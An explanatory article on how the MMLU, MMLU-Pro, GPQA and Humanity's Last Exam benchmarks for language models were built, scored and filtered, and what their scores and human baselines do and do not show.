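# General-purpose LLM benchmarks: how MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are built and what their scores tell a user

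## What are these benchmarks and how is one run?

MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure how well a model performs at some kind of task, such as mathematics or biology. To run one, a tester gives the model every question, compares each reply with an official answer and reports the percentage that match. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

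An item is one question together with its official answer, and the official answers of all the items make up the answer key. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options, only one of which is correct. The wrong options are called distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes them as choices that sound plausible and catch misunderstandings. For example, an item might ask for the probability of getting exactly two heads when tossing three fair coins, with 3/8 as the official answer. A multiple-choice version might offer (A) 1/4, (B) 3/8, (C) 1/2 and (D) 2/3, where 2/3 is meant to catch anyone who divides two heads by three coins. An exact-match item has no options, so the model has to produce 3/8 itself. Most real items are far harder than this one but have the same parts.

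A model's score is its accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Random guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice items, and the score expected from it, called the chance floor, is 25% with four options. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, while the largest reached 43.9%. Some testers rescale scores to remove the chance floor. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, (accuracy − floor) ÷ (1 − floor), with negative results set to zero. The largest GPT-3's 43.9% then becomes about 25%, meaning it had covered a quarter of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The headline figures for these benchmarks are normally accuracy without this rescaling.

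### The benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor with more answer options per question and more problems that require reasoning.

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions. Testers usually run only the 198-question Diamond subset, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, describes as challenging and of higher quality.

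The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 outside contributors created HLE and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Its questions span more than a hundred subjects, and about 14% require the model to read an image as well as text.

| Benchmark | Items | Answer format | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 in the test set | four options | 25% |
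| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to ten options | just over 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | four options | 25% |
| HLE | 2,500 | 24% with five or more options, 76% exact-match | under 5% |

Guessing would score at most about 4.8% on HLE. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the benchmark, and a guesser would get at most one in five of them right (0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8%) and almost none of the other questions.

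The best models now score close to the maximum on some of these tests. Artificial Analysis, which compares models independently, reports a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the full HLE as legacy evaluations. The company's current index keeps HLE-Diamond, a version of HLE with 1,000 open-answer items.

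### One item from prompt to score

HLE's makers have published their instructions to the models, so we can follow the coin question through a run as an exact-match item. The tester's program sends the model the question and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction. The prompt asks for a reply in three labelled parts: an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. The model doesn't see the official answer, and in a closed-book run it also has no web search or other tools.

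Reasoning models then generate intermediate text before they reply, and many have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they compute at this stage. The explanation in the reply might list the eight equally likely outcomes, three of which contain exactly two heads. The answer line reads "0.375" and the confidence line reads "95%".

A program that compared the two answers character by character would mark this wrong, because the official answer is 3/8. HLE therefore uses an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether a reply matches the official answer. For the published results, the judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025. It receives the question, the full reply and the official answer, and fills in a short form. It copies out the final answer from the reply, or enters "None" if there isn't one. It then explains whether that answer differs meaningfully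 from the official one, and enters yes if they match or no if they don't, allowing a small margin of error for numerical answers. It also copies out the confidence score, or enters 100 if the reply doesn't give one.

The instructions forbid the judge to solve the problem or to argue for any answer other than the official one. If the official answer is 3/8, the judge should accept 3/8 or 0.375 and reject 1/2, regardless of how good the explanation is. If the answer key mistakenly gave 1/2, a judge that followed its instructions would mark 3/8 as incorrect.

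There is good evidence for restricting the judge in this way. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They measured agreement with that program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.72 when it had to decide whether an answer was correct without seeing the official one. When the judges were given the official answer, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. No such program exists for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the researchers marked replies by hand. Recent models that were given the official answer agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers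 agreed with each other.

For some questions, checking a reply directly can be simpler than comparing it with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any graph with a certain property, where many different graphs would be correct. HLE largely avoids this problem by requiring a specific, unambiguous answer to each question, though some borderline cases remain, such as how much rounding to accept. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) warns that a different judge or judging prompt could shift results slightly, and asks testers to document both.

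A yes from the judge counts as 1 and a no as 0. The program repeats the procedure for every item, adds up the marks and divides by 2,500, so 500 correct answers give a score of 20%. A separate measure, calibration, uses the confidence figures to show how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it states 50% confidence.

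Testers have to choose how to average the results. MMLU's standard score gives every question equal weight, so subjects with more questions count for more. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several percentage points. Testers may also repeat the run, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the mean.

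### Finding the letter in a multiple-choice reply

A simple program can grade a multiple-choice item without a judge if it can find the chosen letter. The tester specifies an answer format and searches the reply for it. In Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an open-source implementation of the Diamond test, the model is instructed to write "ANSWER:" followed by a letter. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues search for the words "answer is" and a letter from A to J. If that fails, they try a second pattern that uses "Answer:".

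Testers differ in how they score replies that match no pattern. Wang and colleagues' program picks an option at random, so on average the model scores at chance on those items. Epoch AI gives such replies no credit. Under Epoch AI's rule, Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, ten points below random guessing. Epoch AI attributes this to poor formatting, so the score is weak evidence of how much science the model knew.

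A language model can also extract the answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a set-up in which a separate model reads the whole reply and returns the option the tested model finally chose. The instructions tell the extracting model not to solve the question or assess the answer. It can also report that the reply contains no clear choice, or several conflicting ones. Testers then know how often the tested model failed to settle on one option, which a fallback to a random option would hide.

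### The older method: comparing probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Hendrycks and colleagues originally used these probabilities to score GPT-3 on MMLU, instead of having it write out a reply. They gave it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question with its options, and the word "Answer:". They took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice.

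Suppose the model gives A 10%, B 30%, C 15% and D 5% on the coin question. B has the highest probability of the four letters, so the item counts as correct, although 40% of the probability is on tokens that are not option letters. One of those tokens might be the most likely continuation. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which a model would have written "Zygote" but was marked correct because the correct letter ranked first among the four.

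A variant of the method scores the full text of each option. The tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

score of an option = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …

Every term is negative or zero, so longer options tend to score lower, and testers often divide by length to correct for this. A model's benchmark score also depends on which variant testers use. In Hugging Face's 2023 comparison, Meta's largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% on MMLU when only the option letters were scored and 48.8% when the letters and option texts were scored together. The maintainers of the software that produced the lower figure have since changed it to match the original method.

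For finished chat models, testers have largely moved to reading generated answers, partly because many companies do not release the probabilities. Stanford's HELM project switched to generated letters because the interfaces of models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 did not supply probabilities (Mai and Liang, 2024, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*).

The older method can also misread a chat model. If a reply begins "I believe the answer is A", its first token is not an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives a worse example, "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A and the method would record A as the choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two methods on chat models and found that first-token marking heavily misrepresented what the models wrote. When a model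 reasons before it answers, the first token only begins the reasoning, and its probability has little bearing on the final choice.

Developers still use the method early in training, before they have taught a model to follow instructions. Accuracy is a coarse measure at that stage. If the probability of the correct option rises from 5% to 20% while another option stays at 30%, the model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy does not change. Qian and colleagues tested 26 small models during training and found that the probability of the correct answer was a more useful signal than accuracy for models of that size.

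### Why the questions are short and closed

Biderman and colleagues describe a difficulty in testing any language model. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Testers can pay experts to read the replies, which is slow and expensive, use a model to grade free text despite its flaws, or restrict the possible answers so that marking is mechanical. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the last option for MMLU because free text is so hard to evaluate.

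Schools and armies made the same trade-off long ago. Balepur and colleagues trace multiple choice to a Kansas reading test of 1914, and the US Army was using it to sort recruits by 1917. Marking by hand was the bottleneck until IBM helped automate it. Automatic marking saves even more work when testing models. An HLE run produces 2,500 replies across more than a hundred subjects, and no tester could hire specialists to read them all for every new model. With a fixed key, anyone can mark the same replies again and get the same or nearly the same score, and the marker's taste in prose doesn't affect the result.

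Writing the answer key still requires judgement. Some HLE multiple-choice items ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and the question's writer decides which one is correct. Balepur and colleagues cite a study of everyday common-sense questions in which people rated one of the official wrong answers as the most plausible choice more than 20% of the time. Academic subjects leave less room for such disagreement, which is one reason to prefer them for this kind of test.

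Closed marking excludes tasks that have no single short answer. HLE's rules prohibit open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis to a worried patient, design an experiment or manage a long project. Defenders of multiple choice can argue that a model able to pick good answers will probably produce good ones too. Balepur and colleagues object that models are inconsistent between the two, and that people seldom want an answer picked from a list. Using a 2023 study of requests to ChatGPT, they estimate that about 7% asked for an evaluation or comparison and nearly all the rest asked for new text or code.

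Exact-match items partly address this objection, since the model has to produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues argue that reliable LLM judges have removed much of the need to list answer options. But their method, like exact matching, works only when a question is specific enough to have one correct answer, even if that answer can be paraphrased. Testers have to mark longer work in other ways, such as running tests on a program or grading a document against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis uses these methods for most of its current index, in which HLE-Diamond counts for 10%.

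## How were MMLU and MMLU-Pro put together?

By 2020, existing tests were becoming too easy for language models. The best models had beaten the human scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, within a year of its release. Models beat the human scores on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Other popular tests covered common sense that almost every child has. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted MMLU to cover subjects that people have to study. They also wanted to measure what a model had already learned from reading the web, so they did not supply a large set of similar questions to train on first.

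### Collecting MMLU's questions

Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the MMLU questions by hand from free sources online. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which US universities use in graduate admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Other questions came from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at several levels. "Professional Psychology" draws on practice questions for a licensing exam, while "High School Psychology" has questions like those in the Advanced Placement exams American pupils take.

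The 57 subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, science and mathematics, and "Other", which includes medicine, business and facts about the world. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100 and offers the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 would choose 75.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three parts. Five questions per subject, 285 in all, serve as solved examples. Developers can use another 1,540 validation questions to choose settings. The remaining 14,079 form the test, with at least 100 per subject. These parts add up to 15,904, although the paper gives the total as 15,908.

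Testers normally show the model a subject's five solved examples before each test question in that subject. This is called five-shot prompting, and testing without examples is called zero-shot. The examples show the model the expected format, and they raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from about 37.7% to 43.9%.

Five examples can't teach a model much law or chemistry, and far more may not either. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older model, on about 2,000 extra legal questions, and it scored only 32.8% on Professional Law. First training it on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases raised the score to 36.1%.

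Some model developers did not follow the original procedure. By May 2024, Mai and Liang had found that developers often produced their MMLU scores inconsistently, which made the scores hard to compare. Mai and Liang published results that used the same simple prompts for every model.

### The first scores and the human figures

In the original paper, UnifiedQA scored 48.9%, higher than GPT-3's 43.9%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on earlier question-answering datasets.

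Both models' scores varied widely by subject. GPT-3 scored 69% on US Foreign Policy but 26% on College Chemistry, barely above chance. Nine of its ten worst subjects were science or math subjects that rely on calculation. It did better on College Medicine (47.4%) than on Elementary Mathematics (29.9%), though people usually learn elementary mathematics first. GPT-3 could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

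These results are now history. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and by mid-2024 several companies' best models were at about the same level.

Hendrycks and colleagues set two human figures beside the first model scores, and obtained them in very different ways:

| Human figure | How they obtained it |
|---|---|
| 34.5%, people without specialist training | Measured: workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered MMLU questions |
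| 89.8%, "expert-level" | Estimated: top exam results where available, educated guesses elsewhere |

The second figure is based on 95th-percentile scores on the real exams behind the questions, meaning scores higher than those of 95% of candidates. On the medical licensing exam, for example, that score is about 87% correct, which is used as the estimate of expert performance on Professional Medicine.

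The 89.8% expert score on MMLU is an estimate rather than the result of a group of experts taking the test. It combines the best candidates in medicine, law, psychology and other fields, so it describes a panel of specialists who each answer questions in their own field. A single expert would probably score well below it across all 57 subjects. A model that scores 90% has therefore exceeded an estimate of what such a panel could do, which is weaker evidence than beating actual people on the same questions.

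### What reusing exam questions saves and costs

Reusing existing multiple-choice questions saved time and let a group of students cover 57 subjects without recruiting specialists in each. The original question writers had already chosen the distractors and official answers, and some exams had human results to compare with.

MMLU's questions were freely available online before the benchmark existed, so a model's training data may include some of them along with their answers.

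The other weakness is the answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how students collected the questions, but don't mention experts later checking every official answer. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues call the procedure under-documented and estimate that 6.49% of the questions contain errors.

Some of these errors seem to come from copying the questions into MMLU. In College Chemistry, when a question ran over several lines in the source, the end of the question sometimes became option A and the original option D disappeared. Elsewhere, MMLU gives C as the answer where the source gave B. Gema and colleagues also suggest that some questions lost their only correct option when someone cut five choices down to four.

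### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

By 2024, MMLU no longer separated the best models well, because most of them scored between 86% and 87%. Wang and colleagues suspected three causes. Each question had only three wrong options, so a model might find the answer through shortcuts. Most questions tested knowledge and needed little reasoning. Faulty questions also limited how high a good model could score.

The MMLU-Pro team began by merging MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 and removing easy questions. They had eight small open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, answer the MMLU questions and discarded any question that more than four models got right. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, or 42%. Business lost 60% of its questions and mathematics only 16%. If the models had guessed at random, independently of each other, only about 3% of the questions would have been removed, so lucky guesses explain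 few of the removals.

The method is a mild form of adversarial filtering, which keeps only questions that a chosen set of models or people failed to answer. Models rarely choose a wrong official answer, except by luck or because they have memorised it, so a question with a wrong official answer is more likely to get through the filter than a sound one of the same difficulty. This made a later check of the answers more important.

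Wang and colleagues then added harder questions from three sources. The largest was a website of worked problems in science and engineering. The other two were existing datasets: TheoremQA, whose questions require a theorem to solve, and SciBench, which has college-level science problems. TheoremQA's questions came with short answers, but the website's came with full solutions, so OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo extracted a short answer from each solution. It also wrote three wrong options for each question from the website and TheoremQA. People then checked the extracted answers against the solutions and removed questions whose answers were incomplete or wrong.

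GPT-4 Turbo also expanded the questions from four options to ten. It received the question, the four options and the correct answer, and had to write six more plausible but incorrect options. The prompt included a worked example about the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members with a veto and ten rotating members without one. One added option in the example has seven permanent and eight rotating members, and another gives the veto to the rotating members. Someone who only vaguely remembers the answer could eliminate some of the original options but would struggle with near misses like these.

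When a model is asked to write wrong answers, some of them may be right, so the expert review had two phases. Experts first checked the official answers and removed questions that lacked necessary information, depended on an image or did not suit multiple choice. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged distractors that might be correct, and human experts examined them. The table shows what the review found and how many questions in the finished benchmark came from each source.

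| Source | Questions in MMLU-Pro | Wrong official answers found | Distractors found to be correct | Unsuitable questions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6,810 | 350 | 1,953 | 385 |
| Science and engineering website | 4,083 | 483 | 293 | 862 |
| TheoremQA | 598 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| SciBench | 541 | 11 | 15 | 15 |

The reviewers found more than 2,200 distractors that were correct answers, most of which GPT-4 Turbo had written. They deleted these options but kept the questions, so 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions have fewer than ten options and the average is 9.47.

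### Faults that survived the review

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) trace one error that the review missed to a SciBench problem about a hawk that drops its prey from a height of 180 metres. The task is to calculate the length of the prey's curved path. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is among MMLU-Pro's ten options, but the answer key gives 198.7.

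Another of their examples asks how viruses most commonly kill a cell. MMLU's official answer is that they trigger apoptosis, in which the cell destroys itself. One of the options GPT-4 Turbo added is that the cell explodes as the virus multiplies, which Land and Bikel consider equally defensible. The ten-option version therefore lacks the clear best answer that the four-option original had. Both examples come from six MMLU-Pro questions that their error-detection method flagged inside another benchmark, so they show how such faults arise but not how common they are.

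Formatting also revealed some answers. The Kaitchup's *MMLU-Pro Has an Answer Leak (and It’s Just Whitespace)* describes stray spaces at the start of some correct options. According to QuestionWell's *item writing flaws contaminated one of the most widely used ai datasets*, always choosing an option that starts with a space gives twice as many correct answers as random guessing in mathematics, physics and chemistry. QuestionWell promotes its own question-writing model, so its account deserves some caution. The spaces would also raise a model's score only if the model used them as a cue.

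In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues write that MMLU-Pro removes "part of" the trivial and noisy questions in MMLU. In the preprint, they had claimed that it eliminates these questions.

### How far scores fell

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 scored much lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The scores below are for models that reasoned in writing before they answered, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

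| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | 22.8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | 23.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | 27.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | 28.7 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored about two points apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, so MMLU-Pro separated them much better. Gemma-7B's score fell from MMLU to MMLU-Pro partly because it was one of the eight models whose correct answers were used to decide which questions to remove.

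Guessing also scores lower with ten options, but this explains only a small part of the drops from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. If scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets zero, taking the chance score on MMLU-Pro as 11%, GPT-4o drops from about 85% to 69% and Gemma-7B from about 50% to 26%. These are losses of 16 and 24 points, compared with 16 and 29 before rescaling.

The MMLU-Pro results can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from the extra distractors, because the questions changed at the same time. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) offers a closer comparison, with 981 questions that appear in both a five-option and a ten-option test. The tested model answered 919 correctly with five options and 815 with ten, a fall of 10.6 percentage points. It got 115 questions right only with five options, and on 102 of these it chose one of the added options in the ten-option test. That test also shuffles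 the order of the options, so the added ones may not account for the whole fall. A lower score also doesn't mean the test is better, because adding a second correct option would lower scores too.

The evidence that MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning is stronger. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its score rose by only 1.5 points on MMLU but by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, from 53.5% to 72.6%. When Llama-3-8B did the same, its score fell by 3.9 points on MMLU and rose by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

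MMLU-Pro scores have since saturated, as MMLU scores did, meaning that the best ones are too close together or too near the ceiling to tell models apart. For this reason, Vals AI, which runs its own model tests, no longer uses MMLU-Pro for new models. In Vals AI's results as of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 92.38%, less than a point ahead of the next model.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

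Wang and colleagues also wanted scores to depend less on how the prompt is worded. They tested models with 24 reasonable prompts. On MMLU, a model's score generally varied by 4 to 5 points across prompts, and by almost 11 in the worst case. On MMLU-Pro, it generally varied by about 2 points, and by 3.74 at most. A three-point gap between two models tested with different prompts would therefore mean little on MMLU and somewhat more on MMLU-Pro.

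This stability applies to the wording of the prompt but not to the order of the options. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested 13 open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, moving the correct answer to each position in turn while keeping the questions and options the same. On MMLU-Pro, many of the models scored best with the options in their original order.

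## How were GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam written and filtered?

MMLU and MMLU-Pro mostly reuse existing questions. GPQA and HLE asked specialists to write new ones, then filtered them. GPQA tested the questions on people to find ones that specialists could answer but educated outsiders could not. HLE tested its questions on models and kept those that leading systems of late 2024 got wrong.

### Writing and checking GPQA

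Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced GPQA in *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (2023) for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system when they can't easily check its answers. Rein describes this problem as a major motivation for GPQA in a quote published in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* (2026). An experiment on oversight needs questions with known answers that a capable person can't find alone, even with a search engine, because it wouldn't test supervision if the person could look up the answer.

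GPQA's question writers and expert checkers had PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for them. A specialist wrote a four-option question, another specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer then revised it. According to a published summary of the GPQA paper, a third specialist answered the revised version, and three non-experts attempted it with full access to the web but no language models.

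These non-experts had PhDs in other scientific fields, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses GPQA as a test. They spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average and earned bonuses for correct answers.

GPQA's question writers earned $10 for each question, plus $20 for each expert who answered it correctly and $15 for each non-expert who got it wrong. They earned another $30 if both experts were right and at least two of the three non-experts were wrong. A question that everybody answered correctly therefore earned $50. Everybody would probably get an obscure question wrong, or one with a wrong official answer, and it would earn $55. Writers earned the most, $125, when both experts independently reached the official answer and all three non-experts did not.

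On the full set of questions, the experts agreed with the official answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34% of the time. GPT-4 scored 39% in the strongest set-up that Rein and colleagues tried. Random guessing gets 25%, so the non-experts gained little from half an hour of searching. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing gets 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%, the experts score 53%, GPT-4 19% and the non-experts 12%.

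When an expert disagrees with the official answer, either may be wrong. The GPQA team read the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of these disagreements, the expert had admitted or described a clear mistake. Counting those cases as agreements raises the experts' agreement rate by about nine points, from 65% to 74%, the other figure often quoted for GPQA's experts. The higher figure estimates how often specialists would agree with the question writer if they made no obvious slips. The remaining 26% includes both faulty questions and sound questions that were too hard for the expert who received them.

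These scores come from people who answered the questions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues estimated MMLU's expert figure. Such testing is expensive, and GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, or roughly $220 per question.

### The Diamond subset

GPQA has three nested sets: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and the Diamond set of 198. The 65% and 34% figures are for the extended set, which contains every question the team collected.

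A question could enter Diamond if both experts answered it correctly and most of the non-experts answered it incorrectly. It could also enter if one expert answered it correctly and the other made a clear, identifiable mistake. Descriptions of Diamond usually omit this second case. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, gives only the first.

This exception explains why LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3% rather than the 100% that the strict rule would require. If the 81.3% counts two expert answers for every question, about 37% of Diamond's 198 questions, or roughly 74, got in with one wrong expert answer.

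Diamond is harder than GPQA as a whole for non-experts but easier for experts in the relevant field, because the filter removed questions that most non-experts could answer and also questions that the experts couldn't. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* calls Diamond the hardest subset, and Artificial Analysis calls it the most challenging 198 questions, but both descriptions are true only for non-experts. Diamond is useful because the gap between experts and non-experts is wide and there is better evidence that the official answers are right. Two people guessing at random would both pick a given wrong option only one time in sixteen, although two experts can still share a misconception.

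### Comparing models with PhDs

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model was the first to beat human experts on GPQA Diamond. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. On a single attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%.

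That result is now out of date. OpenAI reports 92% for GPT-5.2, two years after GPQA's release, and the best scores have since passed 96%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer includes new models, because the scores have saturated. Today's leading models score well above every human figure for this test. The human figures still need careful reading, because testers often cite them for the wrong questions or the wrong people.

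| Human score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators, each in their own field | extended set |
| 74% | the same people, after discounting clear slips | extended set |
| 81.3% | GPQA's expert validators | Diamond |
| 69.7% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |

Artificial Analysis and *USA* both give 65% and 34% as Diamond results, but the 34% can't be one. If at least two of the three non-experts who tried each Diamond question got it wrong, their accuracy on Diamond was at most 33%. Inspect Evals credits the 69.7% to the GPQA paper, but baoilleach (2026), a science blogger, could not find it in the preprint. OpenAI later compared GPT-4's 39% from 2023 with an "expert baseline of 70%", which matches the result of its own recruits in 2024. Comparing a model's Diamond score with 65% rather than 81.3% adds about 16 points to its apparent lead over GPQA's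 experts.

The 81.3% is biased upward because the experts' answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond. When an unsure expert guesses, a correct guess helps the question get in and a wrong one tends to keep it out, so the score on the surviving questions counts too many lucky guesses. A new group of equally able specialists should do worse, and OpenAI's recruits scored almost 12 points lower. Selection may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many people took part, how long they had or what they were paid.

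Another difficulty is that nobody is an expert in all three sciences. baoilleach objects to calling a score above 69.7% superhuman, since a biologist would not be expected to answer the physics questions well. The objection doesn't apply to GPQA's own experts, who answered questions only in their own fields, so their scores describe a panel of specialists, as MMLU's expert estimate does. The objection may apply to OpenAI's recruits, because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how it matched people to questions.

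An overall average can also hide a low score in one subject. On single attempts, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Its lead over the overall human figure came from physics. OpenAI published no human scores by subject with these results, so readers can't tell whether o1 beat biologists at biology or chemists at chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, but not more capable than a PhD in all respects.

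baoilleach makes a further argument, that three experts sitting together would be expected to get 100%, so the benchmark can't measure superhuman performance. The 100% is too generous, as GPQA's experts missed nearly a fifth of the Diamond questions even in their own fields. But the conclusion mostly holds. Every Diamond question has an official answer from a specialist, and at least one other specialist reached the same answer. A model that gets them all right has matched the combined knowledge of those specialists across three sciences, and done so much faster. Diamond contains no question beyond them on which it could go further.

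### HLE's submissions and model filter

HLE's makers wanted questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many more subjects than GPQA covers. Contributors submitted each question with an official answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, and their name and institution. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a question had to be precise, solvable and original, or at least a substantial synthesis of published work, and a simple web search should not find the answer. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research. The rules excluded material related to weapons of mass destruction.

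Most questions require graduate-level knowledge, but the rules also allowed questions about very specific facts, such as historical details and local customs. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, based on recent research into a medieval tradition of Hebrew pronunciation.

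Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before people reviewed a question, the submission system tested it on several models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images, attempted only the text-only questions. An exact-match question passed only if every model answered it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

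The organisers made this allowance because models can guess correctly by chance. If six models guess independently on a question with five options, there is only a 26% chance that all six are wrong. A rule that required all six to fail would therefore throw out about three-quarters of the questions on which the models could only guess. Allowing one correct answer keeps 66% of them.

When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options. The 70,000 attempts in the table below may therefore include multiple versions of the same question.

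| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | more than 70,000 |
| Submissions that defeated them and went to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review and refinement | 6,000 |
| Questions in the current public set | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a private held-out set. When HLE launched in January 2025, Scale AI said the public set had 3,000 questions. The organisers then invited the public to report errors and checked for questions that a web search could answer, and the public set now has 2,500 questions.

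### Two rounds of human review

In its instructions for reviewers, Scale AI points out that a question may defeat the models by exploiting a weakness in them, without testing advanced knowledge. Two rounds of human review were supposed to catch such questions.

In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees chose questions in their own fields, scored them from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers gave a 0 to questions about ethics, to requests for proofs or explanations, and to anything they could find with a web search. They could accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it, and they could accept a handful of film, television and chess questions.

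For the second round, the organisers picked reviewers who had given especially careful feedback in the first. These reviewers read the earlier comments and scored the questions again, from 0 to 6. They were told to mark down questions that were difficult only because they needed a huge calculation or a computer program, which the tested models could not run. The organisers then chose the final questions.

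Reviewers in both rounds checked whether the answer was plausible but were not required to solve the question. They could stop at that check if they lacked the background or if solving the problem would take more than five minutes. The organisers estimated that an average review would take three to five minutes.

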